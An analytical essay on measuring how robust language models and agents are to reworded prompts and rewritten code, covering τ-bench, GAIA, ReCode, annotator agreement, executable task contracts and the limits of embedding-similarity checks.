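Each average covers all the tasks, so a gain on one task can make up for a loss on another. Here are two invented agents that both solve eight of ten original tasks:

| Original | Number of tasks | Paraphrases solved by agent A | Paraphrases solved by agent B |
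|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 6 | all 5 | all 5 |
| pass | 2 | all 5 | 2 of 5 |
| fail | 2 | none | 3 of 5 |

Both agents solve 40 of the 50 paraphrases, or 80%, so both get a perfect ratio of 1. But agent A solves every paraphrase of eight tasks, while agent B does so for only six, so their all-variants scores are 80% and 60%. Agent B's partial successes on the last two tasks offset its losses in the average but don't count toward its all-variants score.

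If agent B had solved all five paraphrases of those last two tasks, its all-variants score would also have been 80%. An evaluator can rule out this kind of cancellation by requiring the agent to solve the original as well as the paraphrases. Agent B's score would then stay at 60%. Its ratio would be 1.1 before the cap and 1 after it, the same as for an agent whose results never change.

The cap also makes the score slightly too low for an agent that is unaffected by wording. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of the 26 airline tasks, and the evaluator runs it five times on each original and once on each paraphrase. By chance, the uncapped ratio will typically be about 0.1 above or below 1. The cap lowers any ratio above 1 to 1, so the average score is about 0.96. Scores slightly below 1 on τ-bench are therefore not good evidence of sensitivity to wording.

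Models differed more in prompt robustness than in robustness to tool failures or changes in data formats, where most scored near the maximum. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the paraphrases in τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrases do less harm on τ-bench because an agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead it to a completely different web search. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists prompt robustness separately for each agent.

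Princeton's *Key Findings* calls it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical faults but not superficial rewording. The test design may partly explain this. The fault test interferes with 20% of tool calls, but according to the published procedure, the testing software tries up to three times to recover before it returns an error. With the stated recovery probabilities, only about 2% of calls would end in an error the agent has to handle. The paraphrases, by contrast, change the instruction in every run.

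Newer models have replaced all 15 that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Some of the replacements are in the study itself:

| Developer | Older models in the study | Newer models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (with and without extra reasoning) | GPT-5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.7 |

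The models in the right-hand column are no longer the latest either. CRM-Agent-Bench reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, Mahmud and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, and *ReliabilityBench* used two still older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

The Princeton design would work well for an all-variants score because it includes five runs of each original task and five paraphrases of each task. If each paraphrase was run once, the share of tasks with all five paraphrases solved could be compared directly with pass^5 on the originals. The comparison would be much more precise on GAIA's 165 tasks than on the 26 airline tasks or the 20 tasks in ReliabilityBench.

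## Whether the variants really pose the same task

Sometimes a model fails a variant because the variant is wrong. Suppose a rewording tool changes "at least four characters" to "more than four characters" in one of a task's ten variants. A model that correctly follows the new wording will fail the unchanged tests. If it passes the other nine variants, its average on the task is 90%, but its all-variants score is zero.

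### A ceiling on the score

Let *q* be the share of variants that change the task. If these faults are independent and always cause a failure, even a perfect system has only a $(1-q)^s$ probability of solving all *s* variants of a task. Its average success rate across variants is $1-q$, however many variants there are.

| Share of faulty variants | Highest average | Highest score, *s* = 5 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 38 | *s* = 50 |
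|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Annotators saw some change of meaning in about a tenth of ReCode's variants. If every such change caused a failure, independently of the others, a perfect model would solve all 38 docstring variants for only about three of HumanEval's 164 tasks (fewer than one if repeats of the deterministic types bring the total to 50 variants). CodeGen-16B-mono solved all the docstring variants for 21 tasks, even though it solved less than a third of the original tasks.

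The assumptions are too harsh for ReCode. Some changes of meaning may be too slight to affect the tests. The prompts also give the correct outputs for some example inputs, so a model can often recover the task from a garbled description. Faults may also cluster in the same tasks. If they all fell on the same tenth of the tasks, the highest possible score would be 90% for any number of variants.

But these scores are not evidence that ReCode's variants are sound. If fatal faults were independent and equally common on easy and hard tasks, a fault rate of about 2.3% could explain the model's whole fall from 50 tasks to 21. The real rate is presumably lower, since the model must have failed many valid variants too. At 2.3%, even a perfect model would score only about 42%. For it to score 95% with 50 variants, the fault rate would have to be about one in a thousand.

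### What annotators found

Wang and colleagues showed five software engineers 150 pairs of original and altered prompts. The engineers rated the meaning of each altered prompt as exactly preserved (1), slightly changed (0.5) or totally changed (0). For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved". With a random sample of this size, the share among all pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

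*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* repeats the exercise with 300 pairs, 100 for each programming language. Two annotators rated the pairs on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

| | ReCode, HumanEval | ReCode, MBPP | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of originals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Naturalness of variants | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.900 |
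| Similarity of meaning | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Agreement on meaning (kappa) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Multi-Language Perspective* describes its values as fair to moderate and the ratings as reliable. That description is generous, especially for the value of 0.06, which is close to chance level.

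Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, because two people who give nearly everything the top rating will often agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each flag ten pairs out of 100 as changed, but only two pairs are flagged by both. They agree on 84 pairs, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. These annotators agree that most variants are fine but disagree about which ones are faulty, so an evaluator can't reliably tell from their labels which ones to remove.

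One of the JavaScript figures must also be wrong. The study reports an average naturalness of 1.000 for the originals and a kappa of 0.08, but that average is possible only if both annotators gave every prompt full marks, which would make kappa undefined.

The similarity averages don't give a fault rate. An average of 0.95 could mean that one rating in five was a single step below the top, or that one in twenty was zero. Similarly, ReCode's middle option, "slightly changed", could describe a clumsy synonym that nobody would misread, or a switch from "at least" to "more than" that changes the correct output.

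The annotators also had an advantage over the model, because they saw the original next to the variant and knew what the variant was supposed to mean. The examples in *A Multi-Language Perspective* include a function, `getPositive`, that becomes `catchPositive`, and a description that asks for strings "that start get down with a given impart prefix". A stricter test would be to show people only the variant and have them write down the right output for a few inputs.

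Larger samples would help, but not enough. Even if annotators found no faults in 150 variants, a fault rate of 2% would still be possible, and with 38 variants per task that would cap the score at 46%. Reading all of HumanEval's more than 6,000 docstring variants would take a lot of work, so an evaluator could start with the ones that decide the score. These are the variants that strong models fail on tasks where they solve nearly all the others. The annotators shouldn't know which variants the models failed, and the evaluator should drop a faulty variant for every model, not only for the models that failed it.

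### Running tests on rewritten code

Rewritten code is easier to check because a computer can run it. Before testing any agents, Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations, one at a time, wherever it fitted in three Python projects. They then ran the projects' own 42,971 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's tests on every variant and kept the variant only if the same tests passed and failed as on the original code.

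Small rewrites can have distant effects in a large project, so Mahmud and colleagues skip any place where they can't establish that a rewrite is safe. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for pieces of text. A rewritten loop that calls Python's built-in function `next` can break if another part of the file has redefined that name. Even code that never runs can matter, because a program may inspect its own list of variables or methods. A single variant can contain thousands of rewrites, so rare errors add up. If one rewrite in 10,000 were unsafe, a variant with 5,000 of them would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

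Tests can catch a change in behaviour only if they run the affected code with an input that reveals it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes changes that tests without such an input would miss. In a manual check of 63 rewrites, 58 were fully equivalent to the original code, and the other five changed how the program handles a missing value. For example, one compression library used to crash when it received no compressor name, but the rewritten version falls back on a default. The paper still counts the behaviour as preserved, because the file in its test is never empty. That is reasonable for this one test, but the right answer would be different for an agent asked to list every way to crash the library.

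Transformations published as safe may still change what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 of them from four earlier projects, applied them to C and C++ functions and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 did change what the code does. One of these moved a variable's definition inside a loop, although a second loop further down still used the variable.

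None of the 16 transformations that passed came from NatGen, the library that supplied ReCode's dead code, swapped comparisons and switched loops. This is a reason to check ReCode's syntax variants but not evidence that they are faulty, since ReCode uses Python. Hort and colleagues also rejected a transformation after a single error, so the rejection of 23 out of 39 is weak evidence of how many individual variants are wrong.

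An evaluator could easily check ReCode's syntax variants. Each prompt contains the first half of a correct solution, so the evaluator could attach the second half, with any renamed variables updated, and run the tests. This would also expose a subtler difference between a variant and its original. If the prompt stops partway through a loop, changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop can leave the model to write the line that advances the counter, which the original doesn't require.

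### Executable task contracts

An agent's task consists of a request, some data and a set of tools, and only some of the details define what the agent has to achieve. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, want evaluators to write those details down in a form that a program can check. They call the result an executable task contract, and the program applies it to every variant before any agent runs. For an agent that has to pay an invoice from payee A, the contract protects the amount, the currency and the link between the invoice and payee A. A variant is valid if it meets four conditions:

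| Condition | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Does the data still have the required structure? | a required field is missing |
| Permitted edit | Does the contract allow this kind of change? | the edit is in a field that must stay fixed |
| Same task | Are the protected facts, their relations and the accepted outcome unchanged? | the invoice now names payee B |
| Feasible | Can an approved plan still reach the original outcome? | no approved payment route works |

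If the usual payment route is down and an approved backup works, the agent needs a new plan, but the task is the same. Such a variant is valid if the contract permits that kind of edit.

Shahriyar and colleagues also define a score, called worst-case utility, that depends explicitly on the validity rule *p*:

$$W(p) = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}, \qquad m_i = \min_{j \in V_i(p)} r_{ij}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent completes version *j* of task *i* and 0 if it doesn't. $V_i(p)$ is the set of versions of that task that the rule admits, including the original. $m_i$ is the agent's worst result across these versions, which makes this an all-variants score. A looser rule admits more versions, so it can lower the score but never raise it. Two evaluators with identical runs can therefore report different scores if they disagree about which variants count.

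### Why similar text is not enough

Many researchers check validity by measuring how similar two texts are. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar content tend to get similar numbers. Wang and colleagues report average similarities of 0.93 for docstrings and 0.81 for function names as evidence that their variants are valid. *A Multi-Language Perspective* requires similarity above a threshold in its definition of a variant.

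The paper's own figures suggest that this similarity score measures something other than meaning. Docstrings with random capital letters score 1.0, presumably because the embedding model ignores capitals, while back-translated docstrings, which read like ordinary paraphrases, score 0.92 to 0.94. Yet capitals can lower the score sharply in function names. Wang and colleagues mention a similarity of just 0.21 between `interperse` and `intErpErse`.

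Shahriyar and colleagues tested embedding-similarity thresholds on variants of 64 office tasks, such as making payments and booking meetings. Some variants added a misleading note to a record, which left the correct outcome unchanged. Others changed the task itself, for example by swapping the payee. The researchers set each threshold so that 95% of harmless edits in a separate set of tasks would pass. Across four embedding models, the thresholds admitted 75–100% of the variants that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of those that only added a note. Adding a note can change an invoice's embedding more than replacing the payee's name does. One stricter setting rejected all 640 variants with an added note and still admitted 32 of the 128 that changed the task.

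To see how much this matters, they ran four small open models once on every variant and scored the same stored runs under different validity rules. They counted a task as vulnerable if the misleading information succeeded in at least one admitted variant. Like an all-variants score, this lets a single bad result decide the task. The table gives the number of vulnerable tasks out of 64, using one common embedding model for the threshold:

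| Model | Threshold only | Threshold and contract | Contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 64 | 46 | 61 |

With only the threshold applied, Mistral looked vulnerable on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, however, the only successes came from variants that had changed the task, and removing those variants lowered the count to 26. That figure understates Mistral's vulnerability because the threshold had also excluded more than half of the valid notes. Including all the valid notes raised the count to 48. Each task had only two task-changing variants, compared with ten valid notes, but those two were enough to make four different models look equally vulnerable.

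Shahriyar and colleagues built the invalid variants on purpose, so these results don't indicate how common such faults are. They did find one in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for agents. AgentDojo lets evaluators edit text fields in its simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat program. Some of these fields are also channel names, so editing one changes which channel the agent has to use.

Another common check is to replay a saved solution and see whether it still works. In a separate test with 96 versions of 16 simple tasks, the saved solution worked on only 32 of the 64 valid versions. On the other 32, the usual route had been renamed or was down, but the agent could have used the backup. The saved solution also worked on 16 invalid versions, which had been loosened to accept an extra recipient. A successful replay shows that the original outcome is still reachable, but not that the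 task is the same.

A contract's quality depends on the choices of whoever writes it. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 variants under three contracts. Under a contract that accepted only the main route, 64 variants were valid, and under one that also accepted the backup route, 80 were. Under a deliberately careless contract that ignored the recipient, 128 were valid. The first two contracts are both defensible, since some companies would insist on a particular payment system and others wouldn't care. Writing the contract down at least lets readers see which choice the evaluator made. Writing one for open-ended requests is much harder, and no contract can establish that two English sentences mean the same thing.

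### Should unnatural variants count?

A variant can be valid even if hardly anyone would write it. One of ReCode's docstrings begins "WriTe a fUnctiOn to find All woRds", because the tool capitalises each letter with a probability of 35%. The meaning is clear, though most annotators rated such prompts as possible in practice but rare. Random capitals were among the most damaging docstring changes for CodeGen-16B-mono. The all-variants rule counts a failure on one of these prompts the same as a failure on an ordinary paraphrase.

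Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, argue against counting unnatural variants. They had professional developers judge whether 1,098 rewrites of faulty Java code were natural, with five developers per rewrite. At least four of the five found 641 rewrites natural and 214 unnatural, and opinions on the rest were more divided. Changes to whole statements, such as reversing the two branches of an `if`, were judged unnatural 62% of the time.

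Le-Cong and colleagues then ran seven automatic repair tools on the rewritten code. Unnatural rewrites caused 24.6% of the changes in results. They call these changes false alarms and argue that developers who worked on them would waste effort on code that rarely occurs. Leaving out the unnatural rewrites also changed how the tools compared. With all the rewrites, InCoder's rate of correct repairs fell by 9.0% and RepairLLaMA's by 23.2%. With only the natural ones, the drops were 1.5% and 23.1%.

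The term "false alarm" is too strong. Unnatural rewrites made up 19.5% of the total and caused 24.6% of the changes, so each was only about 40% more likely to cause a change than a natural one. The developers also judged whether a rewrite made the code harder to read or broke coding conventions, not how often such code occurs, and plenty of real code is hard to read.

Odd variants should arguably count in full. A person would have no trouble with random capitals, so a model that fails on them is probably relying on the exact form of the text, and the same weakness may show up in more ordinary prompts. Naturalness is also an unreliable reason to exclude variants, since annotators often disagree about it. In ReCode, the annotators' overall agreement (kappa) was 0.36 on the naturalness of variants, compared with 0.52 on meaning. An evaluator allowed to drop "unnatural" variants could also easily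 drop the ones that a favoured model fails.

But if the score is supposed to reflect what users experience, it makes little sense for failure on one bizarre prompt to cancel 37 ordinary successes. The choice of which variants to include can largely determine the result. Dead code, which few programmers would write on purpose, causes almost all of the drop in scores from ReCode's syntax variants. Reporting natural and unnatural variants separately would show readers how much the score depends on that choice.

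An average can give rare kinds of variant less weight, but an all-variants score can't, because each variant is either in the set or not. The nearest equivalent is to draw variants at random, with each kind as common as it is in practice. Mahmud and colleagues' language for describing distributions of rewritten code would suit this if someone could estimate the frequencies.

Even then, the weighting has less effect as the number of variants grows. Suppose 1% of the variants drawn have random capitals, and a model fails all of those but solves everything else. Its average score is 99%, and its expected all-variants score is 95% with five variants per task. With 50 variants, the expected all-variants score falls to 61%, because about two in five tasks include at least one capitalised prompt.
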